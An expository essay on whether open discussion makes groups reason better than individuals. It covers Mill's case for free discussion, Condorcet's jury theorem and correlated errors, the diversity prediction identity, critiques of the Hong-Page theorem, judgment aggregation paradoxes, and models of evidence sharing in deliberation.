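# Collective intelligence through open exchange of ideas: when discussion makes groups think better than individuals

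## The claim, its terms and Mill's argument for free discussion

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve a problem in a way that no member could have managed alone. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle, who suggested in the *Politics* that many people might decide better than a few highly qualified ones. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it requires members to gather information at least partly independently of each other and to turn that information into a solution through social interaction. Insects, fish and birds all show it, and their collective decisions are usually better than those of single animals. Human groups are less dependable, sometimes doing better than their members and sometimes worse.

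According to one long-standing view, people who exchange ideas freely reason, judge and discover better as a group than the same people would separately. The view also holds that each member comes away a better thinker. Either claim can be true without the other. A committee may reach an excellent decision because one member knew the answer and the rest deferred to her without learning anything. Two friends may argue all evening without settling anything, yet both understand the question better the next morning.

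### Aggregation and exchange

Suppose five colleagues sharing a taxi to the airport want to estimate how long the drive will take. If each writes down a number without discussing it and one of them works out the average, they are using aggregation, which means combining separately formed judgments by voting, averaging or taking the median. They are engaged in exchange if they share evidence, arguments or opinions before giving their final judgments. Exchange becomes deliberation when people give reasons and try to reach a shared or better-informed judgment.

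Even without discussion, the average or majority of many separate judgments is often more accurate than most of the individual judgments. This is called the "wisdom of crowds", and the standard example is the guesses at an ox's weight that Francis Galton published in 1907. But averaging does not share what one person knows with the others. In the taxi example, if one colleague knows that a bridge on the route is closed, her estimate still counts for only a fifth of the result. If the five talked, she could tell the others, and all five estimates would improve.

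Conversation could also make the estimates worse. If the most senior of the five announces that the drive always takes forty minutes, the others may move their estimates towards his without learning anything about the road. This is social influence, a change in someone's judgment caused by learning what others think, whether or not they give reasons. Discussion can spread both knowledge and error, so its value depends on which it spreads more.

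### What counts as doing better

Whether a group has "outperformed" individuals depends on which of three common comparisons is used. Suppose the drive takes 60 minutes and the five slips read 40, 45, 50, 65 and 80. The colleagues are wrong by 20, 15, 10, 5 and 20 minutes, an average of 14, and the best of them is wrong by 5. The average of the slips is 56, which is wrong by 4. If the colleagues had instead talked and agreed on 52, they would have been wrong by 8. Their discussion would have beaten the average member, but not the best member or the average of their separate answers.

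The average member is the easiest of these to beat. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, so the average of a set of answers can never lie further from the truth than its authors do on average. With answers x₁ to xₙ, their average x̄ and the truth T:

|x̄ − T| ≤ (|x₁ − T| + … + |xₙ − T|) / n

A group that averages its members' estimates without discussion therefore never does worse than this standard, and usually does better. So beating the standard isn't enough to show that discussion helped a group.

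Beating the best member is much harder, and psychologists call this result an assembly bonus. The standard is a little unfair to groups, since people often learn who was best only after the answer is known, and the best performer on a single question may have been lucky. But the comparison makes sense when one member is reliably better than the rest and everyone knows it, because the group could have asked her instead of holding a discussion.

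The most informative baseline for testing whether discussion itself helps is the simple average of the same people's separate answers, because it keeps the people and their initial knowledge constant and removes only the discussion. When the answer is a choice rather than a number, the baseline is a majority vote of the separate answers.

None of this measures what happens to the members. To measure that, a researcher has to test them alone after the exchange, preferably on a new problem, because someone can repeat an answer she heard in the group without having gained any skill.

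### Three conditions

Much of the research concerns three properties of groups and problems. The first, independence, means that once the true answer is given, knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's. The definition holds the truth fixed because good judges tend to agree simply by being right. If all five colleagues had consulted the same faulty map, they would have made the same error, and averaging their answers would not have removed it. The Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem on majority voting assumes independence, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says more generally that extra members bring no advantage unless they can acquire information at least partly on their own. Exchanging ideas almost inevitably reduces independence, so it helps a group only if its benefits outweigh that loss.

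Cognitive diversity means that people differ in their information, methods or ways of seeing a problem. It gives a group more to exchange, but it can also make exchange harder. People who frame a problem differently may struggle to understand each other, and then the group doesn't use their different information.

Demonstrability is how well someone with the right answer can show the others that it is right. It is high for a sum in arithmetic, where pointing out the mistake usually ends the dispute, and low for a forecast of next year's election. When demonstrability is high, one correct member may be enough for the whole group. Otherwise the others have to judge by plausibility, confidence or reputation, which a mistaken person may also have.

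### What "unfiltered" can mean

People who favour open exchange often ask for it to be unfiltered, which can mean three different things. It may mean that no law or official forbids an opinion. It may mean that nobody loses work, friends or reputation for an opinion, and so nobody has a reason to self-censor. Or it may mean that the discussion has no rules at all, with no chair, turn-taking, standard of evidence or moderator to remove abuse.

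A society can have any one of these without the others. A village with no censor can still ruin a heretic by boycotting their business. A good academic seminar has strict conventions about turn-taking and evidence, but its members can safely defend outrageous theses. An argument for abolishing censorship therefore doesn't by itself justify abolishing moderators, although people often conflate the two in public debate.

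### Mill's argument

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for open exchange in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), which defends "the liberty of thought and discussion". He argues that a government may not silence an opinion, even when the whole public agrees with the government and only one person dissents. He objects mainly because silencing an opinion deprives people other than the dissenter, including those not yet born, of whatever they could have learned from it.

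What they could have learned depends on whether the opinion is true, partly true or false, and Mill takes each case in turn. Finocchiaro (2005), in *Mill's On Liberty and Argumentation Theory*, reconstructed the chapter paragraph by paragraph and counted ten objections that Mill answers. At the end, Mill summarizes his argument as four grounds for free discussion.

The suppressed opinion may be true. Those who want to suppress it will deny this, but they are not infallible. Mill's best-known argument here is that all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility. By this he means that censors decide the question for other people without letting them hear the other side. He does not object to censors feeling certain of their own views.

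An obvious reply is that governments act on fallible judgment all the time. They levy taxes and fight wars that may turn out to be mistakes, and nobody concludes that they should do neither. Why should banning a pernicious doctrine be any different? Mill answers that there is a great difference between presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it, and assuming it true in order to prevent its refutation. The open contest is what entitles anyone to confidence in the first place. A censor who bans the objections destroys the very evidence that could have told him he was right. Mill's example is Newton's physics, which people could not trust so completely if nobody were allowed to question it. (Physicists did go on questioning it, and half a century later Einstein replaced it.)

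Mill also rejects the defense that a ban on challenging a belief is justified because the belief is useful, whether or not it is true. He argues that usefulness is itself a matter of opinion and open to dispute, so the censor is still claiming infallibility, but about the belief's usefulness instead of its truth.

Mill's argument rests on a theory of how people come to hold sensible views. He has little faith in unaided judgment, and reckons that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging and the hundredth is only comparatively better. He thinks people still arrive at sensible views because their errors are "corrigible", meaning that they can correct them through discussion and experience. Experience is not enough without discussion because few facts are clear without interpretation, and people must be free to challenge one another's interpretations.

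A silenced opinion may contain part of the truth even if it is mostly wrong. Mill considers this the most common case. His example is Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when nearly all educated people admired it. Mill thinks Rousseau was on the whole further from the truth than his contemporaries, but saw what they had missed about the worth of a simple life and the hypocrisies of artificial society. Educated people kept these ideas after the rest of his doctrine had lost its influence. Mill says much the same of political parties. A party of order and a party of progress each see what the other neglects, and each keeps the other within reason. This is an argument from what is now called cognitive diversity.

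Mill argues that even when the received opinion is wholly true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice and lose their understanding of the reasons for it. He allows an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side and a student can learn the proof without meeting a doubter. On other subjects, finding the truth depends on weighing conflicting reasons, and "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." One has to hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them and will defend them in earnest, not just from one's own teachers, with the refutations attached. In modern terms, Mill expects the benefits of discussion to be greatest where demonstrability is low, which is also where a group has most trouble telling who is right.

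Mill's last ground is that when nobody contests a true belief, people forget what it means as well as the reasons for it. He says the early Christians felt the force of their creed because they had to defend it against a hostile world. Later Christians inherited the creed, and most of them honour its maxims about poverty and forgiveness but follow the customs of their class. Mill expects more doctrines to become undisputed as knowledge grows, and he counts that as progress. But he wants teachers to find some substitute for the missing opponent, as Socrates did with his questioning and the medieval schools did with their formal disputations.

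Mill's view that social penalties did more harm than legal ones in the England of his day also bears directly on the claim about groups. In 1857 a court in Cornwall sentenced a man to twenty-one months in prison for offensive words about Christianity, some of them written on a gate. Mill was appalled, but he thought social stigma was far more effective than the law. For anyone whose living depends on the good will of others, the threat of losing it is as effective as the threat of prison. Such pressure leads people to disguise heretical opinions rather than give them up. Mill thought it did the most damage to the orthodox, who dare not follow a line of thought for fear of where it might lead.

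Mill also concedes that free discussion often makes sectarians worse, since they reject a truth all the more violently when an opponent proclaims it. He thinks the collision of opinions benefits the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". This is hard to reconcile with the hope that everyone who takes part in an exchange will think better for it. Mill does hold that nobody ever became wise except by listening to what others could say against him, but he is describing people who seek out objections, and he doesn't claim the same benefit for people who merely encounter them.

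Mill opposed both legal bans on opinions and social punishment for holding them, but he still wanted standards for how people argue. The chapter ends with what he calls the "real morality of public discussion", under which people should condemn dishonesty, malice and bigotry in the way someone argues, whichever side he is on, and honour anyone who states an opponent's case fairly. Mill thought the law should not enforce these standards. Turner (2021), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal symposium on Mill and free speech, collected passages from Mill's other writings in which he accepts restrictions on private libel, incitement to treason, and threats to public peace or decency. Macleod (2021), in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, reads "discussion" in the chapter as a technical term for stating and considering claims that can be true or false. On that reading,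 the argument covers a pamphlet, as well as a satirical cartoon that helps people think through a policy, but burning a flag would need a different defence.

### Does truth win?

Mill's argument is often summarised as the claim that truth wins in a free marketplace of ideas, but the market language is not his. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made it famous when he wrote of "free trade in ideas" in his 1919 dissent in *Abrams v. United States*, a case about anti-war leaflets. Holmes had reread *On Liberty* earlier that year, but he and Mill had different ideas of truth, according to Ten Cate (2010) in *Speech, Truth, and Freedom*. She argues that Mill thought societies could make progress towards truths that hold whatever anyone believes, while Holmes meant little more than whichever view comes to dominate. Moore (2023), in *Post-Truth Politics and the Competition of Ideas*, adds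 that many of Mill's examples come from parliamentary debate, a contest with strict rules before an audience that has power to decide. He also points to Mill's fondness for the devil's advocate, someone who tests a case that nobody believes by arguing for it. The market comparison fits this practice poorly, because it would be like the state subsidising goods that nobody wants to buy.

The market version of the claim is easier to attack, and Goldman and Cox (1996) challenge it on economic grounds in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*. They take the thesis to be that people will possess more truth in total if market forces alone regulate speech, and they argue that economic theory does not support it. Defenders of the thesis misunderstand what perfectly competitive markets maximise and pay too little attention to how real markets fall short. One problem peculiar to information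 is that buyers do not know what a message contains before they buy it, and may be unable to judge whether it is true even after they receive it. Economists do have a result in which competition forces sellers to disclose the truth, because buyers assume the worst of anyone who keeps quiet. But Goldman and Cox note that it holds only where buyers can verify what the seller discloses, a condition close to demonstrability, and where somebody can punish lies.

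If people seek comfort as well as truth from ideas, Moore observes, even a well-functioning market will deliver a mixture of the two. According to *The Worst Test of Truth*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, existing securities and mail fraud rules regulate information more aggressively in commerce than elsewhere, on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth.

Mill would have agreed with much of this. He calls the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood". He says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down every time. He also thinks people are no more zealous for truth than for error. The one real advantage he grants to truth is that if it is suppressed, others will tend to rediscover it until it reappears in a tolerant age, which may take centuries.

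The reply on Mill's behalf therefore doesn't claim that free discussion guarantees finding the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, Mill argued that unrestricted discussion is the best mechanism available for finding the truth, compared with an arbiter who declares what is true and suppresses the rest. Macleod also finds it clear that Mill did not think free discussion sufficient for knowledge, but notes that Mill shifts between calling it necessary and calling it merely conducive. The weaker claim is enough here, because Mill's argument requires only that people be more likely to correct their errors with discussion than without it.

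The reply works against censorship, but it is weaker against two other alternatives to free discussion, which are the subject of most of the modern evidence. The first is discussion under rules. Goldman and Cox end by comparing the free market in speech with an adversarial system such as a law court, which excludes some evidence and gives each side its turn. Mill's comparison with censorship leaves open whether structured discussion would do better than unrestricted discussion. The second alternative is aggregation. A person can oppose all censorship and still think that committee members should write down their estimates and average them before anyone speaks. Mill never considered that possibility, and nothing in the chapter rules it out.

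### What evidence could test

Part of Mill's case is beyond the reach of experiment. Whether a censor assumes his own infallibility is a question about justification, and no data will settle it. The rest depends on how people and societies in fact behave. Turner stresses that the argument is contingent in this way: if free discussion turned out, under some circumstances, to hinder people from learning from each other, that would be an important finding for Mill himself. His chapter relies on at least these factual premises:

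- People correct more of their mistakes when they hear objections than when they have only their own experience to go on.
- Listeners who have no stake in a dispute can tell the better argument from the worse more often than chance would allow, including on questions where nobody can prove the answer.
- Dissenters know or notice things that the majority has missed, often enough to repay the trouble of hearing them.
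- Having to answer real opponents gives people a better understanding of their own opinions, and an opponent who believes what he is saying does this better than a second-hand summary of his case.
- Social penalties lead people to hide opinions without giving them up, and they narrow the thinking of people who were never dissenters.
- Suppression can delay a true idea for generations, and thought becomes more active when authority loosens its hold. Mill names three such periods: Europe just after the Reformation, the Continent in the later eighteenth century, and Germany in the time of Goethe and Fichte.

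## Theorems about combining separate judgments

The oldest theorem about group judgment concerns people who vote without talking to each other. Condorcet stated it in 1785 and Laplace proved it formally in 1812, but it was then forgotten until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century. It covers a choice between two options, one of which is correct regardless of what anyone thinks. It assumes that the voters are competent, meaning that each has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct option, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority than a smaller one, and this likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows.

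For an odd number n of voters with competence p, the probability of a correct majority adds up the chances of every winning split:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. Suppose competence is 0.6. With three voters, the chance that all are right is 0.216 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. This probability rises to 0.753 with 11 voters and 0.979 with 101, even though each voter is still right only 60 percent of the time and has learned nothing from the others. When competence is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With competence 0.4, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2 percent of the time.

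The premise of equal competence matters because, without it, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best voter alone. If one voter is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent, their majority is right 79 percent of the time. *Jury Theorems*, a survey by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes an extreme case in which each new voter is so much weaker than the last that the majority vote of a huge group does no better than a coin flip. The best rule for independent voters of unequal competence is a weighted vote, but a group can use it only if it knows roughly how competent each voter is.

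### Why huge crowds can still be wrong

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that if each voter had a 0.51 probability of being right, a group of 100,000 would choose correctly with a probability of about 0.99999999987. No real electorate is that reliable, so at least one of the theorem's premises must be false. They reject the premise that voters judge independently, which they argue fails even if voters don't copy each other.

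In one hypothetical example, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers never speak to each other, but they all read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are. They also share theories about how to interpret the figures. Evidence that misleads one competent economist will probably mislead the next. Anything that affects several voters' judgments at once can correlate their errors in this way, even a hot courtroom that makes every juror inattentive.

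Suppose the evidence is sound in three cases out of four, and each voter is then right with probability 0.7. In the fourth case the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right with probability only 0.3. Each voter is still right with probability 0.6 overall, but the errors are no longer independent. If one voter is wrong, the chance that the next is wrong rises from 40 percent to 47.5 percent. The table compares the majority's reliability under these assumptions with its reliability in Condorcet's original case.

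| Voters | Independent errors | Misleading evidence in one case out of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.642 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.711 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.750 |

The right-hand column never rises above 0.75, however many voters join, because a bigger crowd is more likely to be wrong in the misleading cases.

Independence becomes plausible again if the theorem is applied to one case at a time, with the shared evidence held fixed, because only individual luck and attention then vary between jurors. But the competence assumption then fails, because the evidence in a particular case can mislead most jurors, as when an innocent defendant happens to look exactly like the murderer on the security camera footage. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that Condorcet's two premises are never justified together.

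Their repair still assumes that voters judge independently within each case, but it requires only that they tend to be competent across cases. Easy cases must be at least as common as equally hard ones. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as likely as one of 0.3. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty unless misleading cases never occur. This result favours a large jury over a small one, but it gives no reason to trust a unanimous crowd whose members all read the same newspaper. Deliberation can matter in this version because it may change the evidence that voters share.

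Direct copying also makes groups less reliable. In one model that Dietrich and Spiekermann review, each voter follows an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise votes on his own judgment. A very large group remains almost certain to be right only if the probability of following is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is a voter's chance of being right when he judges for himself. If p is 0.6, the limit is one in six. Above that limit, whenever the leader is wrong, too few voters reach the right answer on their own to form a majority.

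The theorem also assumes that people vote for what they believe, but they may have reason not to. For example, one of 11 jurors may have private evidence that points to guilt. Her vote matters only if the others split five to five. If they are all voting on their own evidence, hers would make it six pieces to five in favor of guilt. That is hardly enough to convict, so she should vote to acquit. If every juror has evidence of guilt and reasons this way, they acquit a defendant whom all of them have reason to think guilty. Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that many people vote like this, since even a slight wish to vote honestly would outweigh the tiny chance of casting the deciding vote.

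### The diversity prediction identity

When the answer is a number, a piece of algebra replaces Condorcet's theorem. Let the estimates be s₁ to sₙ, their average c and the truth T. Each person's error splits into two parts, the distance from the crowd's average and the crowd's own error:

sᵢ − T = (sᵢ − c) + (c − T)

Square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term, 2(sᵢ − c)(c − T), averages to zero because deviations from an average always cancel. What remains can be rearranged as:

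(c − T)² = average of (sᵢ − T)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

When a crowd's estimate is the mean of its members' estimates, its squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page call this the diversity prediction theorem and use the variance as the measure of diversity.

Suppose three people estimate 80, 100 and 150, and the truth is 120. Their squared errors are 1,600, 400 and 900, which average 966.7. The crowd's estimate is the mean, 110, and the three estimates' squared distances from it are 900, 100 and 1,600, which average 866.7. The difference between the two averages is 100, which is the square of the crowd's error of 10.

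More diversity can raise or lower the crowd's error, because changing the variance requires changing the estimates, and that usually changes the individual errors too. If the person who said 80 says 20 instead, the variance rises from 866.7 to 2,866.7, but the average individual squared error rises by more, to 3,766.7, so the crowd's squared error goes from 100 to 900. If the person who said 150 had instead said 180, the variance would also have risen, but the crowd would have been exactly right. The identity holds in all three cases, so nobody can use it to work out which kind of diversity to add.

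Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, finds this mistake in work by prominent advocates of diversity. The political theorist Hélène Landemore wrote that adding a unit of diversity reduces a crowd's error as much as adding a unit of ability. Page said in a lecture that a large collective error requires small diversity, but a crowd's predictions can vary widely and still produce a large collective error. Romaniega also notes that Page avoided the mistake in a book, where he warns against picking a team simply for the widest spread of predictions.

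The identity shows why averaging can't remove a shared error, such as the one from the taxi passengers' faulty map. If everyone's estimate rises by 30, the variance stays the same and the crowd's average also rises by 30.

### "Diversity trumps ability"

Hong and Page's better-known theorem, published in 2004, concerns search. It is only loosely a theorem about separate judgments, because its problem-solvers build on one another's results. Each solver is a fixed rule that takes a starting point and returns a stopping point, and every possible point has a value. The solvers are looking for the point with the highest value. The theorem needs these assumptions, some of which Hong and Page left unstated:

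- All solvers value the points in the same way, no two points have equal value, and one is the best.
- A solver never moves to a worse point, and it gains nothing from a second turn on its own result.
- Every solver fails to reach the best point from at least one start.
- From every point except the best, at least one solver can move.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.
- A group works as a relay, each solver starting where the last one stopped, until none can move.
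- The supply of identical copies of each solver is unlimited.

One group consists of solvers drawn at random. A second group of the same size consists of the best performers from a larger pool, drawn separately at random. With probability one, there are group and pool sizes for which the random group outperforms the group of best performers.

Romaniega gives a small example with four points, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The table shows where each of three solvers stops.

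| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

If all four starts are equally likely, Solver 1 averages 3/4 and the other two average 11/16 each. Solver 1 is the best, but it gets stuck at b, so any number of copies of it would still average 3/4. The three different solvers together always reach d, so they average 1. From a, for example, Solver 1 moves to b, Solver 2 moves to c, and Solver 1 finishes at d.

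In Romaniega's example, Solvers 2 and 3 together beat Solver 1, although each is worse alone. His own table shows this, but he says that no group can beat Solver 1 without including it. From a, Solver 3 reaches b and Solver 2 reaches c, and the pair averages 13/16 over the four starts. That weaker solvers can together beat a better one is the most interesting possibility in Hong and Page's idea, and it depends on the weaker solvers getting stuck in different places.

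In 2014 the mathematician Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that Hong and Page's theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It was false because their assumptions allowed two points to have equal value. One solver could then move from the first point to the second and another could move back, without either ever getting closer to the best point.

To show that the corrected theorem is trivial, she imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that contains all six. The best fifty from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver. Since copies add nothing, the theorem compares the complete set of solvers with the best solver alone. Its assumptions guarantee that the complete set always succeeds and that the best solver sometimes fails.

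Hong and Page introduced their paper with the example of an employer who has 1,000 applicants and must choose between the twenty with the highest scores and twenty picked at random. Romaniega objects that the theorem has no bearing on that choice, because the twenty highest scorers would be different people, not identical copies of one person.

Daniel Kuehn replied to Thompson in 2017 that the problem of ties was minor. He argued that shoppers who are indifferent between an apple and an orange still buy one, and that a tie-breaking rule would likewise get the solvers moving. Romaniega, who quotes the reply, answers that such a rule can choose between the two tied points but can't take anyone to a third, better point that no solver knows how to reach. Romaniega is right about the counterexample. The theorem does hold if, from every point short of the best, some solver can make a strict improvement,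 but adding this condition assumes even more of what the theorem is supposed to prove.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which has held up better than the theorem. They placed 2,000 points in a ring and gave each one a value. A solver was a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. It looked ahead by each length in turn, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three helped. Of the 6,840 possible solvers, ten chosen at random did better as a group than the ten that were best individually.

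Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing lists place by place. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity on that measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Daniel Singer later defended the diversity explanation with another measure, which he called coverage diversity. The original measure is flawed because it rates the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although both solvers use the same three step lengths. A group can therefore get the maximum score while trying few step lengths, so Thompson's test is stronger evidence against the measure than against diversity itself.

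### Landemore's argument for democracy

Landemore used Hong and Page's work to argue for democracy. She argued that because nobody can predict which problems a country will face, nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking it will need. The simplest way to make sure that way of thinking is present is to include everyone. She concluded that a large inclusive group should therefore decide better than a small group of experts, a claim she called "numbers trump ability".

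Romaniega replies that the theorem assumes a good deal of ability, because no solver ever makes a solution worse. It also implies that every group ends in unanimity, whereas Landemore accepts that real deliberation rarely does. To show how much the result depends on such assumptions, he proves an opposite theorem in which one member of the diverse group moves from one particular solution to a worse one, and discussion ends if two members undo each other's moves. The diverse group then sometimes gets stuck, and a less varied group of people who never err always beats it. This result depends on its assumptions as much as Hong and Page's does, and Romaniega acknowledges that it has no social content.

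Landemore has since narrowed her position. In a conference draft, *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) reject the charge of triviality, arguing that every theorem's conclusion, including Condorcet's, is already contained in its premises. That is true, but it doesn't quite answer the objection. Few people could guess that if 101 independent voters each have a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority will be right 98 percent of the time, but anyone can see without mathematics that a group assumed always to succeed will beat a solver assumed sometimes to fail.

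Landemore and Sakai searched 2,662 works citing Hong and Page and based their conclusions mainly on ten that had replicated or analysed the model. Diverse groups usually beat groups of high ability when the values of neighbouring points were almost unrelated, as in the original ring. When the values rose and fell smoothly, so that finding one high point gave a clue to where others lay, groups of high ability generally did at least as well, and often better. In intermediate cases, the outcome depended on whether members took turns or all searched at once and then continued from the best result. Landemore and Sakai now favour ordinary citizens where politics is unpredictable, and a growing role for experts as problems become more regular. They also acknowledge that nobody has formally proved that numbers trump ability.

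Two of the papers Landemore and Sakai reviewed are more cautious. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues varied the randomness of the landscape, found the original result sensitive to it, and advised against reading such models too broadly. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues criticise the use of the model in the debate over democracy and rule by experts. They note that no solver understands the problem on a nearly random landscape, so a high score there is a poor measure of expertise. According to Landemore and Sakai, Holman's team also found that a mixture of experts and non-experts did best on more regular problems.

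Landemore can still use the theorem to argue for including people who get stuck in different places, provided that the group can tell when one of them has found an improvement. In the model it always can, because every solver sees the same values. Improvements are therefore perfectly demonstrable in the model, but much less so in a parliament debating pensions. The theorem also assumes that including everyone adds more useful differences than errors, and whether that is true depends on the actual voters.

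### Majorities that contradict themselves

Groups often have to judge several connected questions, and even a good voting rule can then produce contradictory answers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give the example of three climate experts who vote on whether greenhouse gases will exceed a certain level by 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice if they do, and whether it will be free of ice. The first expert says yes to all three. The second accepts only the first claim, and the third accepts only the second. Each expert is consistent, but the panel concludes, by two votes to one on each question, that the gases will exceed the level, that the ice will disappear if they do, and that the ice will not disappear.

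Numerical estimates are prone to the same problem. In their other example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the first two.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
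| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

The first two medians multiply to 2,756, but the median GDP is 2,900. The averages multiply to 3,090, but the average GDP is 3,016.

Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions are linked in this way, no rule can meet all of six conditions. The rule must accept any set of consistent individual views, return a consistent group view, count everyone equally, and show no favour between two rival views that divide the group. It must also settle each question using only the answers to that question, and leave the group's answer unchanged when another member adopts it.

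The last two conditions guard against manipulation, though they look the easiest to give up. Without them, someone can sometimes pull the result towards his own opinion by misreporting it. Averaging violates the last condition. In the earlier example of 80, 100 and 150, the third person could raise the average from 110 to 160 by claiming 300, while the median would stay at 100.

This is one reason why Dietrich and List prefer the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Nobody gains by exaggerating, and a few absurd guesses hardly affect it. A version of Condorcet's guarantee also applies. On any question where people tend to be competent, a larger group's median is more likely to be correct, though the probability again stops short of certainty if some cases are misleading. But the medians on linked questions can contradict each other, as the GDP example shows, except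 in special cases such as when the same expert gives the middle answer to every question.

A panel can avoid contradiction by voting only on the basic questions and deducing the rest. The economists would take the medians for output per worker and number of workers, multiply them, and report a GDP of 2,756 billion. The climate panel would vote on the first two claims and conclude that the ice will disappear, although two of its three members believe it won't. Someone must also decide which questions are basic, and the choice may not be obvious in a system as interconnected as an economy or a climate.

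## Models of people who exchange evidence

Condorcet's theorem assumes that each voter has a fixed chance of being right, so it can't show what happens when voters share information. A model of discussion has to start with the evidence behind the votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann proposed such a model in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2022) and developed it further in the published version (2024).

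### Sharing and absorbing

A group has to choose between two options, one of which is correct. The members draw on a set of sources, which can be facts, arguments, or even the look on a defendant's face. Each source's evidence is a number, which is positive if it favours the correct option and negative if it favours the wrong one. Its size measures the strength of the evidence. The numbers follow a bell curve centred on +1, so most sources favour the correct option, but any of them can mislead.

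Each voter has access to some of the sources, adds up their numbers and votes according to the sign of the total. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that no voter could do better with the same evidence if the two options are equally likely at the outset and the sources err independently.

Discussion has two steps. Each person who has a source shares it with a certain probability. If anyone shares it, each person who lacks it absorbs it with a certain probability. These probabilities can vary with the source, since a statistic is easier to pass on than a complicated argument, and with the person, since some people explain badly or don't listen.

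Suppose Ana has only the evidence e₁ = −1, Ben has e₁ and e₂ = +0.5, and Cleo has only e₃ = +2. Ana and Ben vote for the wrong option and outvote Cleo, although the three pieces of evidence sum to +1.5. When they then talk, Ana absorbs e₂ but doesn't follow Cleo's argument, while Ben and Cleo absorb everything.

| Voter | Evidence before | Total before | Evidence after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
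| Ana | e₁ | −1 | e₁, e₂ | −0.5 |
| Ben | e₁, e₂ | −0.5 | e₁, e₂, e₃ | +1.5 |
| Cleo | e₃ | +2 | e₁, e₂, e₃ | +1.5 |

The majority is now right, even though Ana still isn't. Had she absorbed e₃ as well, the vote would have been unanimous.

The vote before the discussion went wrong partly because it overcounted evidence that more than one person had. Evidence e₁ influenced two votes, while the stronger e₃ influenced only one. The vote also gave Cleo and Ben equal weight, although Cleo's total evidence was four times as strong as Ben's.

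Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a further failure, which can arise when evidence matters only in combination. It can't occur in this example because the numbers add up. The two adapt a case from the economist Paulo Barelli and his colleagues, in which a committee wants to appoint a candidate only if she is a political moderate. One member has heard that she is far to the left and another that she is far to the right. Each report alone is a reason to reject her, but a member who hears both has reason to think that they are exaggerated and that she is somewhere in the middle.

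Even the complete evidence may mislead, which limits what discussion can achieve. If there are m sources and their numbers have standard deviation σ, a person who had them all would be right with probability Φ(√m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2, a person with one source is right 69 percent of the time and a person with five is right 87 percent. If only five sources exist, no group can do better than 87 percent, however large it is.

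Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that a very large group reaches this ceiling without discussion if each member has a probability above 0.871 of knowing each of the five sources. Each member then has a better than even chance of knowing all five (0.871⁵ is about one half), so fully informed people form a majority. Few real electorates are that well informed. With discussion, the group can reach the ceiling if each member has the same probability of either knowing a source at the start or absorbing it later. In one of their examples, each person has a 20 percent chance of starting with any given source, a 50 percent chance of sharing it if they have it, and an 85 percent chance of absorbing it if others share it. In a large group, somebody will almost certainly mention each source, so each person ends up knowing it with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.88, just above the threshold.

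Discussion can't supply evidence that no member has, unless it prompts someone to think of a new argument. A group usually needs more members to get such evidence.

### When sharing makes the vote worse

Dietrich and Spiekermann also ran simulations, mostly with nine people and five sources. When everyone shared a good deal and every source was equally easy to pass on, discussion raised the majority's accuracy in all the scenarios they report. They found these exceptions:

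- Members start with private evidence that overlaps little or not at all.
- Members rarely share but readily absorb. In the simulated case, they share any given source only one time in ten.
- Some evidence is far easier to share than the rest.
- Some evidence is far easier to absorb than the rest.
- One member shares everything and the others share nothing.

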